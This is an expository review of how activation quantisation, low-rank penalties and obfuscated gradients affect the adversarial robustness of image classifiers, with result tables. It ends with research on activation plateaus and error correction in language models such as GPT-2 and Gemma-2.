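Inside a network, there is a further difficulty for rounding, because small changes can grow from layer to layer. If layer i stretches distances by at most a factor Lᵢ, the whole network stretches them by at most the product L₁L₂ ⋯ Lₙ. With a factor of 1.2 in each of 20 layers, that product is about 38. Lin and colleagues compared the activations of clean and attacked images after the first convolutional layer. Three-bit rounding brought them closer together when the attacker could change each colour value by at most 1 or 2, but pushed them further apart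 when the attacker could change it by more than 3. The differences were larger still in later layers, and they grew most in the networks with the fewest bits.

They therefore added a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, which keeps each layer's weight matrix W close to one that preserves distances. In this experiment, they attacked with the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which takes a single step along the gradient and changes every colour value by the full limit of 8.

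| Bits per activation | Accuracy, usual training | Under attack | Accuracy, with penalty | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

When a network is trained in the usual way, reducing its activations to five bits barely lowers its accuracy on ordinary images but lowers it by nine points on images altered to fool it. An experimenter who tested only ordinary images would conclude that the discarded precision didn't matter.

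With the penalty, rounding no longer makes the network easier to fool and adds up to 2.7 points of accuracy under attack. Most of the improvement comes from the penalty, which adds about ten points to the full-precision network. This gain largely disappears under PGD, a better attack. With the same limit of 8, a one-bit network trained with a somewhat stronger penalty classified 4% of the images correctly, compared with 1% for the ordinary network. *Adversarial training*, which includes adversarial examples with their correct labels in the training data, gave 43%, and combining it with the penalty and one-bit activations gave 50%.

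### Hidden gradients

Rounding can also make a network look harder to fool than it is. FGSM computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Rounding is flat everywhere except at its thresholds, so if a network rounds its input or activations, the computed gradient is zero almost everywhere and x′ is the same as x. The attack fails, but the images that fool the network still exist.

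In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Flat or broken steps such as rounding are one cause. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists two others: randomness in the defence, and long chains of computation in which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. Athalye and colleagues developed ways to attack each type. For rounding, an attacker can use the straight-through estimator, which is also used to train quantised networks. Lin and colleagues already attacked their rounded networks this way, so their results don't have this problem with hidden gradients.

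Comparing white-box and black-box attacks can expose hidden gradients. A *white-box* attacker has full access to the network. In the *black-box* tests here, the attacker computes changes on a separate network and hopes they also fool the target. A white-box attacker could use those same changes, so it should do at least as well. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats a network that resists white-box attacks better than black-box ones as a strong indication of hidden gradients.

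Lin and colleagues applied the test to an earlier defence by Rakin and colleagues, which rounds activations after a tanh function. They adversarially trained three ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10.

| Activations | Ordinary accuracy | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| 2 bits after tanh | 81.6% | 71.0% | 61.6% |
| 2 bits after a clipped ReLU | 79.0% | 48.9% | 59.4% |

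The tanh network appears to gain 20 points of accuracy under white-box attack, but black-box attacks reduce its accuracy to 61.6%, four points below the full-precision network. Its real accuracy against a white-box attacker can't be higher than that. The ReLU network, also rounded to two bits, shows no sign of hidden gradients and no gain in accuracy. Lin and colleagues therefore attribute the hidden gradient to tanh, which is nearly flat for large inputs.

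A defence that passes such checks may still fail against an attack designed for it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a widely used list of five warning signs misses some cases of hidden gradients.

### Training for fewer dimensions

A network can also learn to use fewer dimensions during training. In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) added a penalty for the distance between each activation vector and the product of that vector and a learned matrix of limited rank. Minimising this penalty pushes the activations towards a flat, low-dimensional space. The finished network doesn't use the matrix to classify images. They trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and attacked with 20 steps of PGD, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8 or 20.

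| Network | White-box, limit 8 | White-box, limit 20 | Black-box, limit 8 | Black-box, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual training | 31.0% | 4.5% | – | – |
| ResNet-50, penalty in one layer | 78.5% | 76.6% | 56.8% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-18, usual training | 26.7% | 2.3% | – | – |
| ResNet-18, penalty in one layer | 31.3% | 15.7% | 60.8% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-18, penalty in two layers | 37.6% | 23.6% | 62.5% | 25.8% |

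The ResNet-50 result is the most impressive but also the least believable, because it shows two signs of hidden gradients. Changes computed on another network did far more damage than changes computed on the ResNet-50 itself, and making the limit on the changes two and a half times as large barely helped the white-box attacker. The ResNet-18s gained between 5 and 11 points at the lower limit and showed neither sign, so the penalty may help somewhat.

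Sanyal and colleagues ran the black-box attacks to guard against this problem, and concluded that the penalty also helps against them. But they computed the changes on the normally trained network and compared the penalised network's black-box accuracy with the normal network's white-box accuracy. Changes fitted to one network tend to lower that network's accuracy most. A fairer test would compute the changes on a third network and use them against both.

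They also report that truncating a network's activations after training doesn't make it more robust. In the last layer of a network close to neural collapse, truncation can hardly help, because the readout barely uses the discarded components, so the margins stay nearly the same whether or not an attacker has altered the image. Yadav's nine-component ResNet-18 was therefore probably as easy to fool as the original. In the normally trained networks that Sanyal and colleagues attacked, about ten dimensions already contained nearly all the variance of the last layer.

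### Small random changes in language models

Language models tolerate large random changes to their activations. In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated GPT-2's residual-stream vector at one token towards random directions, keeping its length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, which moves the vector by 2 sin 20°, or 68% of its length. The region around a real activation where predictions barely change is called an *activation plateau*. When they started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change at once.

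Keeping only the signs of a vector's entries (binarisation) rotates the vector by about 37° if the entries are normally distributed. If this rotation affects a language model the way a random change would, the model could tolerate binarisation at an early layer without making any special use of signs.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activation vector after the first layer and moved it step by step from one prompt's value to another's. The output stayed nearly constant for long stretches and then changed abruptly, usually only once. Meanwhile, hundreds or thousands of gate units changed sign, so the output doesn't depend on each of those signs separately. Untrained models had no such stable regions. In a companion study of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the boundaries between regions were sharper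 in models trained with more computation.

One explanation for the plateaus is *error correction*. A model may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't quite perpendicular. Each active feature then produces a weak false signal for many others, and later layers have to suppress these signals to compute reliably. They would probably suppress a random change too, because it also produces weak signals for many features. A change along a single feature's direction should have a larger effect on the output.

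The first evidence for this was weaker than it looked. Heimersheim and Mendel found that changes towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than random changes, but later added a note that better random baselines might explain most of the difference. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes Gurnee's finding that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it changed the model's predictions more than a random change of the same length. But Lee and Heimersheim found that these reconstruction errors no longer looked unusually harmful when compared with an improved random baseline.

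Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoid the problem by comparing each direction with mixtures of itself and another. Suppose a change has coordinates a and b along two directions that affect the model equally, and the change leaves the plateau when

|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ

reaches a fixed value. With p = 2, only the length of the change matters. With a larger p, an even mixture has to be longer than a change along one direction, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). They estimated p from many pairs of directions at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B.

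| Kind of direction | Median p |
|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 |
| Directions optimised for a large effect on later layers | 2.16 |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.02 |
| Top principal components | 1.97 |

Directions from matched prompts also had p above 2 in five other models. The effect is small, since a p of 2.3 means a mixture has to be only about 5% longer. The effect may be larger for the model's true features, which the experimenters can only approximate. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions and fell towards 2 as the directions were rotated away from them. The top principal components behaved like random directions, so later layers don't seem to treat them as features.

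Plateaus don't protect a model against deliberately chosen changes to its activations. The effect on the model's predictions varied by a factor of up to about 70 across the directions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, and untested directions might have even larger effects. But an attacker normally controls only the text and can't set the residual stream directly.

Plateaus also complicate the damage tests, because later layers may partly repair an activation before it affects the answer. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared real activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. The next few layers usually lengthened the real vectors a little but shortened many of the artificial ones. In the best layer of each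 model, ranking vectors by this change in length placed a real vector above an artificial one 97% to 99.7% of the time. After more layers, the artificial vectors grew at nearly the same rate as the real ones, which suggests that the model had moved them towards more typical activations. PCA can't distinguish the two sets, because they have the same principal components and explained variance.
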